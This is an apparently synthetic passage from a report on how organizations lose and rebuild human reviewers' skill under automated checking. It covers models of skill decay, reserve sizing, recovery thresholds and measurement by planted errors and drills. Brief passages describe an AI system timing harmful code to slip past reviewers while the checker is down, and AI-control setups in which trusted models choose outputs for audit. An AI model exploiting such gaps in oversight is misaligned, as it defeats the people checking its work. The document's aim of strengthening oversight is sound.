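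|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best automated checker has given up routine checking by hand and keeps only a little training. It chose this knowing that it would lose skill and bear all the harm from the errors it missed. Over a long history that includes periods when the checkers work and periods when they fail, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. When the checkers fail, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other organization.

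A low average rate of missed errors gives little protection if the errors come when checking is weakest. Gan and Gan point out that a strategic attacker would choose the start of an interruption after a long working spell, when 78.5% of errors get through. An AI system trying to get harmful code past its reviewers could do the same if it could tell that the checker was down.

The result depends on people adding useful evidence while the checker works. It can reverse if the organization tolerates very few false alarms and has a weak checker, because a skilled person may then make the checker more useful. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead assumes that human skill matters only when the AI fails, so greater accuracy doesn't by itself make skill less valuable. Greater reliability still does harm, because workers need their skill less often and have fewer chances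 to practise it. The largest share of a skill gap that a worker can close in one period is proportional to the probability that the AI works multiplied by the probability that it fails. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% lowers this product from 0.09 to about 0.01, so relearning becomes about nine times slower.

### Recovery after the checker fails

When the checkers fail, the organization that had the best one detects 53.5 percentage points fewer errors than the one that had the weakest. After ten periods, the gap is about six points. This is a fast recovery from a deep fall, and it follows from how Gan and Gan assume that people regain skill:

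skill next period = q × skill now + new skill

Here q is the survival rate, 0.85 in the illustration. The equation is a step-by-step version of the one used earlier for the team of 100 reviewers. A given amount of training adds the same amount of skill no matter how little the staff have left, and it takes effect in the next period.

How much an organization trains its staff during an outage also depends on how long it expects the outage to last. In the illustration, a failed checker has an 88% chance of still being down in the next period, so the organization has good reason to train. If a failure in one period did not make failure in the next more likely, the organization would train no more during an outage than before it. An organization that expects its checker back soon may therefore put off retraining, and keep putting it off if the repair takes longer than expected.

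Staff can also detect more errors immediately by accepting more false alarms. If the organization with the best checker lets the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% when the checker fails, it detects 50.6% of errors rather than 21.5%. This doesn't make staff more skilled, and they have to investigate or hold back far more good work, but it may be a sensible temporary measure while training takes effect.

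### How large a reserve should be

An organization that can't wait for new training needs a reserve. Gan and Gan derive its size from the survival rate q and the lead time L, which they measure in periods. Suppose the checker fails now, and training that starts now first helps L periods later. Until then the stock of skill only shrinks. A share q of it remains after one period, q² after two, and q^(L−1) in the last period before help arrives. The stock must still meet the requirement in that period, so

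starting stock × q^(L−1) ≥ requirement

and therefore

starting stock ≥ requirement × q^−(L−1)

With q = 0.9 and L = 4, the organization needs 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, times its requirement. If it started with exactly the required amount, it would have 90% of that amount after one period, 81% after two and 73% after three.

The next table applies the rule to other survival rates and lead times. Each entry is the starting stock as a multiple of the requirement.

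| Survival rate per period | Lead time of 2 periods | 4 periods | 8 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 | 3.19 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 | 11.64 |

Keeping a reserve of skill is impractical when lead times are long and people forget quickly, though either condition alone is manageable. An organization that loses 20% of its skill per period and has a lead time of 12 periods would have to keep 11.64 times the skill it needs, which few could do. Shortening the lead time to four periods would cut the multiple to 1.95.

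Trainees in the pipeline reduce the reserve an organization needs. If the survival rate is 0.9, a stock at the required level loses 10% in each period. Trainees who add 10% of the requirement in every period replace that loss exactly, so the organization needs no reserve.

A demanding target already requires a lot of skill, and the reserve adds to that. In Gan and Gan's illustration, detecting 90% of errors without a checker takes 8.31 units of skill, but the organization with the intermediate checker has only 2.46. If that organization also had to wait four periods for new training, the rule would require 8.31/0.85³, or about 13.5 units, more than five times what it has.

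An organization may not need so much. It can delay risky decisions, suspend a service or keep a second checker. Its staff may also regain skill by checking more work by hand during the interruption, which the rule leaves out. If none of these is possible, it could set a minimum standard for skill. In the illustration, requiring enough skill to catch half of all errors without a checker adds nothing to the costs of the organizations with the two weaker checkers. It adds about 15% for the one with the best checker, whose costs are still by far the lowest of the three.

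### A model with a point of no return

In Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, the stock is people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it through exploratory work, such as making their own diagnosis, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. The stock z runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

dz/dt = ηs·z^γ·(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)·z

The part before the minus sign is the inflow. In it, s is the amount of exploratory work, from 0 to 1, and η is how effectively that work builds capacity. The factor z^γ makes rebuilding depend on existing capacity. Battu sets γ at 2, so halving z cuts this factor to a quarter. The reasoning is that an hour of practice achieves more where there are still mentors, working routines and people who remember how things were done. The factor (1 − z) slows growth as capacity approaches its maximum.

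People lose capacity at a rate of ρ(1 − s)z, where z is the capacity they have, s is how much exploratory work they do, and ρ scales the rate. The loss is therefore proportional to existing capacity, and it is faster when people do less exploratory work.

AI enters through s. In Battu's illustration, s is 0.85 without AI and falls to 0.25 under full AI use, because people accept the AI's answers and do less of their own searching. The other parameters are η = 4 and ρ = 1. Without AI, the equation becomes

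dz/dt = 3.4z²(1 − z) − 0.15z

Capacity holds steady when inflow equals outflow. Apart from z = 0, this happens when z(1 − z) = 0.15/3.4 = 0.044, which gives z ≈ 0.046 or z ≈ 0.954. The higher value is stable, since capacity returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower value is a threshold below which capacity keeps shrinking even though nobody is using AI any more. At z = 0.04, for example, inflow is 0.0052 and outflow is 0.0060. At z = 0.10, inflow is about 0.031 and outflow is 0.015, so capacity grows.

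Under full AI use, capacity is lost faster than it is gained at every level above zero, so it falls towards zero for as long as full use lasts. With these parameters, the higher stable level disappears once AI use passes about 58% of its maximum.

Capacity recovers if people stop using AI before capacity falls to 0.046. Past that point, returning to exactly the same working conditions as before doesn't restore it, an effect called hysteresis. The overloaded software teams described earlier had a similar problem, because their backlogs could keep growing after demand returned to normal.

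An organization below the threshold can still recover, but withdrawing the AI would not be enough. Battu suggests rebuilding capacity directly, for example through retraining and apprenticeships, or changing the conditions so that the threshold falls. If staff raised their exploratory work from 0.85 to 0.95, the threshold would drop from 0.046 to about 0.013, and an organization at 0.04 would recover.

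An AI system might increase exploratory work rather than reduce it if it asks people for their own diagnosis before it answers, or helps them compare several hypotheses. In Battu's model, such a system would raise capacity and lower the threshold.

### A worked example

Battu doesn't report recovery times, but we can calculate them by solving the equation with the parameters above. Suppose capacity starts at its stable level of 0.954, people switch to full AI use, and they later stop using AI completely. The table shows how long capacity takes to fall to various levels and then to recover to 0.90.

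| Lowest level | Time to fall from 0.954 | Time to regain 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.06 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 19.7 |
| Below 0.046 | More than 5.1 | Never |

Even in a model with a point of no return, capacity can fall by almost half, or by almost four-fifths, and recover in about the time it took to fall. Recovery takes longer than the fall only when the fall is very deep. Requiring capacity to return to 0.95 instead of 0.90 would add about 0.9 time units to each recovery, which is a large proportional increase after a shallow fall and a small one after a deep fall.

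Near the threshold, small delays greatly lengthen recovery. An organization that stops using AI after 4.0 time units, when its capacity is 0.10, recovers in 5.7 units. If it waits another 0.75 units, its capacity falls to 0.06 and recovery takes 11.8 units, about twice as long. If it waits until 5.1 units, it cannot recover without further help.

Battu argues that people with little adaptive capacity can still do familiar work well, so managers may not notice the loss until the tasks change.

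### Which assumption rules out recovery

Gan and Gan assume that training adds the same amount of skill however much the staff already have, whereas Battu assumes that it adds much less when capacity is low. Many real teams probably fall between the two. The earlier example team, in which every five reviewers could train one new colleague a year, had no threshold because its training and its losses both fell in proportion to the number of reviewers.

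Changing γ from 2 to 1 in Battu's equation, and nothing else, shows how much this assumption matters. Halving capacity then halves its contribution to rebuilding instead of quartering it. Under full AI use, capacity levels off at 0.25 instead of falling towards zero. After people stop using AI, it returns to 0.90 within about 1.2 time units, however long they had used it. Some of this improvement occurs because γ = 1 speeds up rebuilding at every level of capacity. But the threshold disappears because, as capacity approaches zero, inflow and outflow now shrink at the same rate.

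Recovery also becomes possible if some capacity comes from outside. Fisheries research offers a parallel. Canada's northern cod stock collapsed in 1992, and the authorities closed the commercial fishery that July. More than two decades later, the stock was rebuilding slowly and still far below its 1980 level. Classic models had predicted a faster recovery because they assumed that a depleted population grows easily. *Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (Cuenda, Llorente and Capitán, 2019) studies a model in which a fish population can be trapped at a low level. If enough fish arrive from elsewhere at a constant rate, the trap disappears, and the population recovers once fishing falls sufficiently.

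The same change removes the low stable state in Battu's equation. With s back at 0.85, a constant inflow of just over 0.0017 per time unit is enough, which is about 1% of what an organization at full capacity loses and replaces in the same time. Recovery would still be slow with such a small inflow. Capacity takes about 23 time units to climb from zero to 0.90 with an inflow of 0.005, and about nine with an inflow of 0.02.

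A single organization's outside inflow could be experienced people hired from other employers. The FAA's recovery after 1981, which relied on outside recruits, shows that a very large loss need not be permanent, although there could still be a threshold at some lower level. An AI laboratory could recruit reviewers from a university or a competitor. If the whole field had lost the skill, there would be nobody to recruit, so permanent loss is more plausible for a profession than for one employer.

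People may also be able to relearn a skill after losing it completely. The model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) represents this ability with a small number, ε. If ε were zero, a population with no skill could never recover. Recovery takes 77.8 time units when ε is 0.01 and 28.0 when it is 0.25, so making relearning from zero 25 times harder lengthens recovery less than threefold.

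Park and colleagues call the loss practically irreversible and say that a society that relies on AI for a decade would need centuries to recover. This is hard to defend as a general claim, because in their own equation, once people work without AI, even a little relearning speeds up further relearning. Recovery could take months or centuries depending on the rate of learning, which they estimated from international school test scores rather than from any observed recovery.

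*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models public trust in AI-driven governance. In its baseline version, a controversy lowers trust but doesn't change the rules by which trust rises and falls. If those rules allowed recovery before the controversy, they still allow it afterwards. The paper states that it does not model irreversible tipping, so its results can't reassure an evaluator who fears that a serious error might change how people respond to good news.

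### When people can relearn but don't

Recovery can fail even if everyone is able to relearn. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who each choose between working with AI and working alone. Working alone is worth the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while working with AI is worth a fixed amount b. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with AI use. From time to time, people look at a randomly chosen colleague and are more likely to copy that colleague's choice if it is working better than their own.

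Someone who gives up AI after years of relying on it starts with little skill and gets poor results, and will probably go back to AI before relearning enough to impress others. In the simplest version of the model, experts start using AI only if b is above 1, but a population that already depends on AI returns to independent work only if b is below about 0.32. Between these values, the population stays as it is. These figures assume that people relearn at a fifth of the rate at which they reconsider whether to use AI. If they relearn twice as fast, the lower value rises to 0.49, which makes it easier to return to independent work. The rate at which people forget doesn't affect the lower value.

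How fast people forget affects how easily a population gets stuck. Lambiotte simulated a temporary improvement in AI, such as a period of low prices, that raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. When the improvement lasted 15 time units, the population went back to working without AI in all 20 runs. When it lasted 17, the population stayed dependent in every run, even after b returned to 0.6. Seventeen time units is roughly four months if people reconsider their choice about once a week. With much slower forgetting, the improvement had to last about 37 time units.

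Two populations with the same average skill and number of AI users can still end in opposite states. In one set of simulations, a unit of skill contributed about three times as much to recovery if it belonged to someone working without AI rather than to an AI user. An AI user's skill continues to decline, and colleagues can't see it in the results.

The trap depends on people copying what currently works, without considering that they would improve with practice. Under the model's learning rule, someone with no skill who works without AI reaches a skill of 0.6 in about 4.6 time units, or under five weeks if people reconsider weekly. An employer could end the dependence by requiring everyone to work without AI for slightly longer than that, since they would then get better results alone than with AI at b = 0.6. A profession spread across thousands of competing firms has no such authority,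 and any firm that tried it alone would lose output in the meantime.

### Models without measured parameters

None of these models can give a recovery time in weeks or years. Gan and Gan describe their parameters as illustrative rather than estimated, and Battu and Lambiotte say they have not calibrated their models against data. One of Battu's time units could be a month or a decade, so only comparisons between times are meaningful, and even these depend on the parameters. If η were 2 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 0.046 to about 0.098. An organization at 0.06, which recovers in 11.8 time units in the worked example, would then never recover.

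Park and colleagues fit their model mostly to data about skill loss. From the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, they inferred that doctors' capability declines by about 2% a week. This assumes that the whole fall in detection was lost skill caused by AI, which the study could not establish. They based each such estimate on a single decline, so the data could not have contradicted the model. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the existence of a threshold. Testing for a threshold would require observing people after they stopped using AI.

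Other modellers have been more open about relying on guesses. A system-dynamics model of AI governance, also from 2026, traces how advances in AI lead to public harm, anger and eventually regulation. Its builders put everything on a scale from 0 to 1 and corrected the model using their own sense of what was plausible. They admit that combining so many uncertain claims makes the results partly arbitrary.

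Critics of such models object that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The builders reply that having to choose numbers made them notice assumptions they had never examined, and that their list of known unknowns grew as they worked. They regard the diagram of causes as their main product and use the simulation mostly to check that the diagram makes sense.

This is a good reason to build the model, but not to rely on its forecasts. If modellers revise a simulation whenever its results seem implausible, a plausible result is weak evidence that the simulation is right. They had also not yet systematically tested how much the results change when its inputs change. Building a similar model could still help an AI laboratory, because managers would have to write down how many months a new reviewer needs before working alone, and might discover that nobody knows.

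Some conclusions depend on fewer guesses than others. Gan and Gan prove that their result about better checkers holds for a wide range of parameters. Their reserve rule doesn't depend on how the organization makes its decisions, and they propose ways to measure the three numbers used in it. Battu's threshold is much harder to establish, because it depends on how quickly people rebuild capacity when they have almost none left, and an organization can't safely run its capacity down to measure that rate.

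## Whether rebuilding rates can be estimated in advance

To decide how large a reserve to hold, an organization needs to know its survival rate and lead time. To predict a full recovery, it also needs to know how much a month of training or hiring adds. It can estimate some of these numbers from ordinary staff records, but others only by testing people without their usual tools.

### Measuring skill with planted errors

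Gan and Gan propose the most detailed method in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Reviewers judge a set of cases, some containing a known error, without the automated checker. Real errors may be too rare to fill such a test, so the organization plants errors in work it has already verified. For example, a laboratory testing how well its staff check AI-written research could add a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test to sound analyses.

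The test uses both the hit rate, the share of faulty cases a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases she flags. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0, and 5% of it lies below −1.645, so z(0.05) = −1.645. A reviewer who flags half of the faulty cases and 5% of the sound ones has a d′ of 1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound cases at the same rate has a d′ of 0, no matter how many errors she catches.

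The square of d′ is more useful because it equals the total evidence in Gan and Gan's model. In this example it is 2.71. If the squared d′ of people without special training is 0.25 on the same cases, the reviewer's skill accounts for the remaining 2.46. Testing her again with the checker on shows how much the checker adds.

An organization can measure the survival rate of a reviewer's skill by testing her repeatedly. If her skill falls from 2.46 to 2.09 over a period without practice or training, 85% of it has survived. Few reviewers stop practising completely, so an organization would normally record everyone's practice and training and fit Gan and Gan's skill equation to their scores. The fit gives q, the survival rate between tests, and the rebuilding rate, which is how much skill an hour of practice adds.

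Luck makes the estimate of q too low. A reviewer who was lucky in the first test will usually score lower in the second even if her skill is unchanged, so skill seems to fade faster than it does. Suppose reviewers' true skill varies with a standard deviation of 1, and chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. A true survival rate of 0.85 would then look like about 0.52. With a lead time of four periods, the organization would think it needed to hold about seven times its required skill, when 1.6 times would be enough. Gan and Gan suggest scoring two halves of each test separately. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so an analyst can use one half to correct for chance in the other.

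### How many cases a test needs

A chance error of 0.8 is realistic. Gan and Gan calculate that testing this reviewer on 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for its square. This is precise enough to show that her score of 2.71 is well below the 8.56 needed to detect 90% of errors. But it is much too coarse to show the 0.37 units that a reviewer who doesn't practise loses in one period in their illustration.

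The easiest improvement is to add sound cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms, because five in 100 cases could easily have been three or eight. With 400 sound cases, the standard error of d′ falls to 0.16. But each of the two tests would need roughly 3,600 cases of each kind for a loss of 0.37 to be twice its standard error.

No single reviewer could judge that many. An organization could pool the results of 36 reviewers who each judged 100 cases of each kind, but this would give only the team's average rate, not any one person's. It could also wait longer between tests. After five periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.37, and roughly 200 cases of each kind would be enough to detect it. The reviewers would have to go without practice throughout, so this suits a few volunteers better than a whole team.

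Planted errors also measure only how well people detect the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A checker may fail because the work has changed, leaving reviewers with unfamiliar cases. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the cases they would face during an interruption, but the organization has to guess what those are.

AI developers already have one good supply of planted errors. Researchers in AI control look for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and they write attacks that such a model might attempt. In some of their setups, a weaker, trusted model chooses which outputs people audit, and the researchers assume that an audit reveals any attack. Gan and Gan point out that developers could use the same attacks to test the auditors. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the auditors' skill was fading.

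Such tests can't show why skill declined. To find out whether a new checking tool is responsible, Gan and Gan propose introducing it to teams in random order and regularly testing how well every team works without it. Researchers could then compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it. They could also randomly assign some teams to extra training, to see whether it prevents the decline.

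### What training records can forecast

Lead time is easier to estimate, because most employers have records of when each trainee started and qualified. Gan and Gan use the time trainees take to become competent as the lead time. This is a cautious estimate, since trainees may start to contribute earlier. The same records show how many people are already in training, and so how much skill the employer will gain even if it does nothing more.

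A simple forecast multiplies the number of trainees by the share who usually qualify, but small organizations have few past trainees from which to estimate that share. If 14 of the last 20 qualified, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. To gain ten qualified reviewers, the organization might need from 12 to 21 trainees.

Training times can also look too short if the programme is new. Everyone who has qualified from a two-year-old programme took less than two years, because the slower trainees haven't finished. An employer can avoid this mistake by asking what share of each intake had qualified after 12, 18 and 24 months.

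A more serious weakness is that a shock can change the rates. After the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the FAA lost far more of its recruits for control centres than the 35% it had planned for. An employer can partly allow for this by repeating its forecast with fewer instructors. If each instructor can supervise two trainees, a team that loses five of its ten instructors can train only ten people at a time instead of 20, however many it recruits.

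Headcounts can hide a loss of expertise because they count every person equally. Bradley Crowell, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warned Congress that the reactor licensing agency had lost its most experienced people and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

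### Drills that take the tool away

An organization can also withdraw a tool for a planned period and measure how far performance falls and how quickly it recovers. This is more reliable than asking people whether they could cope. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a test of 30 experienced airline pilots. Eighty percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots flew by hand using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4.

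Drills can still make people look better prepared than they are. The audit cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events, some in the predictable way common in airline training and others with less warning. It found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. People may also keep using the tool if they can. One pilot who conducts official evaluations told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes.

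A short drill shows more about the fall in detection than about its recovery. In Gan and Gan's illustration, detection keeps improving for at least ten periods after the checker fails, so a one-period drill would miss most of that improvement. It might show no improvement if staff know the checker will soon return.

To estimate how fast skill returns, the organization has to act as if the outage would last. It could give a few reviewers the training it would offer in an emergency and keep testing them for months. Meanwhile, it could still use the checker for real decisions, but hide the results from those reviewers.

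Withdrawing people is less informative. If a laboratory sends two of its five senior reviewers on leave for two weeks, it will learn which decisions nobody else can make, but not how long a replacement would need to acquire the missing skill.

Drills could also help test for a point of no return. Battu suggests giving people AI for different lengths of time, then withdrawing it and setting them unfamiliar problems. Researchers would randomly assign some of them to retraining. If people recovered by themselves after short exposure but only with retraining after long exposure, this would be evidence of a threshold.

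His strongest test would bring groups to the same level of AI use by different routes. One group might increase its use gradually while another cut back from heavy use. If both then solved new problems equally well, only their current use of AI would matter, and a model with a stock of capacity would be unnecessary. Both experiments would deliberately allow some people's skills to decline, so researchers should run them on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

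### Slower recovery as a warning

A system approaching certain kinds of threshold recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. An organization could in principle use this effect, called critical slowing down, to detect such a threshold before crossing it.

In Battu's model, if capacity dips slightly below its stable level, the gain exceeds the loss and closes the gap. Near the threshold a dip produces only a very small excess, so the gap closes slowly. With Battu's assumption that γ = 2, a small gap shrinks at a rate of

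r = ηs × z × (2z − 1)

where z is the stable level. Without AI, r is 4 × 0.85 × 0.954 × 0.908, or about 2.94. The time constant, which is the time a gap takes to shrink to 37% of its original size, is 1/r, or 0.34 time units. The table gives our calculations for higher levels of AI use.

| AI use (share of maximum) | Exploratory work, s | Stable capacity | Threshold | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
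| 0% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 42% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.7 |

At 55% AI use, just before the stable level disappears, capacity has fallen by only a third, but recovery takes eight times as long. An organization that timed its recoveries would get a much clearer warning than one that measured only capacity.

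Ecologists have observed this slowing in living systems. In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, Veraart and colleagues (2012) grew cyanobacteria under increasingly strong light, which eventually makes the population collapse. The closer the population was to collapse, the more slowly it recovered from small disturbances. In *Generic indicators for loss of resilience before a tipping point leading to population collapse*, Dai and colleagues (2012) found similar slowing in yeast. Yeast cells share the sugar they break down, so a sparse population grows poorly. This resembles Battu's assumption that people rebuild capacity more easily when they already have a lot of it.

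There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. For *Early warnings of regime shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

In all three experiments, the researchers chose a system they expected to collapse or change. Outside such experiments, false alarms are a serious problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance and found that common warning signs often appeared anyway. Studies that look for warning signs only in systems known to have collapsed can therefore make the signs seem more reliable than they are. Veraart and colleagues also concluded that random fluctuations make it impossible to predict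 when a collapse will happen, though slowing might help rank systems from resilient to fragile.

Recovery can also slow when there is no point of no return. If γ in Battu's equation is 1 instead of 2, the time constant rises from 0.31 without AI to 4.0 under full AI use, yet capacity still recovers fully once people stop using AI. An organization that took the slower recovery as proof that a point of no return was near would be wrong.

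An employer can also cross a threshold without any warning signs. If it moves from no AI to full use in a single step, capacity starts to collapse without first passing through the stage in which small recoveries become slower.

Timing the recovery from a small disturbance is probably impractical for reviewers' skill, because the effect would be smaller than the chance error in an ordinary detection test. It is more useful for quantities that computers record continuously, such as a backlog. Suppose a team can review 50 software changes a day and receives 40. A one-day holiday leaves 40 changes waiting, and the team clears the backlog in four working days. If it receives 48 a day, clearing the backlog from the same holiday takes 24 working days. By timing the recovery after each holiday, a manager could notice that slack was disappearing before the team missed any deadlines. But the recovery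 times would be misleading if reviewers cleared the backlog by reading less closely.

### Rules that require recent practice

Some regulators require regular practice instead of estimating how fast each person's skill fades. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, an American power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning. At reactors that don't produce power, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and returning takes six supervised hours. Operators also take an operating test and practise specified emergencies every year, according to Gan and Gan. In February, the NRC (2026) listed the rules on operators' licences among those it planned to revise, but these minimums were still in force in mid-July.

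The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, or in an approved simulator. A pilot who hasn't must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres and must then certify that the pilot is proficient.

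Pilots can quickly meet this requirement again because airlines already have simulators and qualified supervisors. According to *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* in the aviation magazine Flying, many domestic pilots practised landings in simulators during the pandemic, something previously routine mainly for relief pilots on international flights.

Neither rule shows how quickly skill fades or returns. The 40-hour requirement, for example, is the same whether an operator has missed one quarter or several. Gan and Gan suggest starting from the level of detection an organization needs. In their illustration, a reviewer with 2.46 units of skill loses 0.37 per period, so her practice and training must add 0.37 to keep her at that level. If tests showed that an hour of unaided checking added 0.02 units, she would need 18.5 hours per period.

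Setting a minimum in this way requires a record of how much people practise. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no method for determining how often they did so. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but there was no industry-wide analysis to confirm this. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and none specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually in initial simulator training.

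The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots received enough manual practice in training. The FAA agreed, and replied that a new rule already required more manual flying in training. Airlines did not have to comply with the rule until 2019, and the FAA had not explained how it knew the requirements would be sufficient. The auditors also wanted measures of how well pilots monitor automated systems, but the FAA refused to base training on such measures. Both recommendations were unresolved when the audit appeared.

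An AI laboratory could collect this information more easily, because its review software could record whether the automated checker was on during each code review. The laboratory could then calculate the hours of unaided practice, but not how much anyone learned from them.

### Indicators of a capability stock

Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, suggest that repeatedly handing work to AI may reduce a society's future supply of expertise. They list possible indicators of this loss, including the number of people who can work independently, how well people recover after automation fails, how many complete their training, and how many different solutions people can produce unaided. They call the idea a hypothesis and say it is "not yet a validated stock measure".

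Their indicators describe different things. The number of independent practitioners is a stock, while the number completing training each year is an inflow, so it makes no sense to add them into a single score. Performance after a failure is the most relevant to recovery, but observing it requires a drill or a real failure. Battu suggests similar measures, such as how long people take to diagnose an unfamiliar fault and how fast they recover after losing AI assistance.

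### What can be measured for each safety stock

| Safety stock | Measurable now | Only bounded | No accepted unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification capacity | Departures, training times, detection of specified errors | How fast skill fades and returns | Ability to find errors nobody anticipated |
| Robustness | Effort needed to break or repair a model in a given test | Resistance to unknown attacks | Overall robustness |
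| Organizational slack | Uncommitted hours, time to clear a backlog | Hours managers would release in a crisis | None, since hours are an adequate unit |
| Evaluator credibility | How often an evaluator publishes results that others can check | Shortest plausible recovery time | Trust |

Even setting an upper limit on the loss of verification capacity requires a lot of data. If a reviewer gets the same score on two tests of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the chance error is large enough that she could still have lost most of her skill. If 36 reviewers took the same tests and their average score didn't change, their employer could rule out an average loss of more than about 15%.

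Robustness is the easiest safety capacity to experiment on, because developers can damage a copy of a model, repair it and attack it again. Each result applies only to the attacks they try. Researchers have measured the effort needed to break a model in different units (training examples, expert hours and dollars), and no accepted method converts between them. A developer can therefore estimate how long a particular repair would take, but not how long it would take to restore robustness in general.

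Slack can be measured in hours, but time records may be wrong if staff hide their shortcuts, as they did at the car maker. How quickly an organization can restore slack depends mainly on what its managers are willing to postpone. Managers could set a lower bound on the slack they could restore by agreeing in advance which projects they would stop and counting the hours this would free. The estimate is credible only if the people on those projects have the skills needed for the repair.

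Credibility is the hardest to measure, because survey answers may not match what people do. An evaluator can still estimate a minimum recovery time from how often it publishes results that others can check. If it publishes one every six months and its main users would want four sound results, recovery would take at least 18 months, even if the first of the four were due immediately. The evaluator could ask those users now how many results they would want, though they may not know how they would react to a real error.
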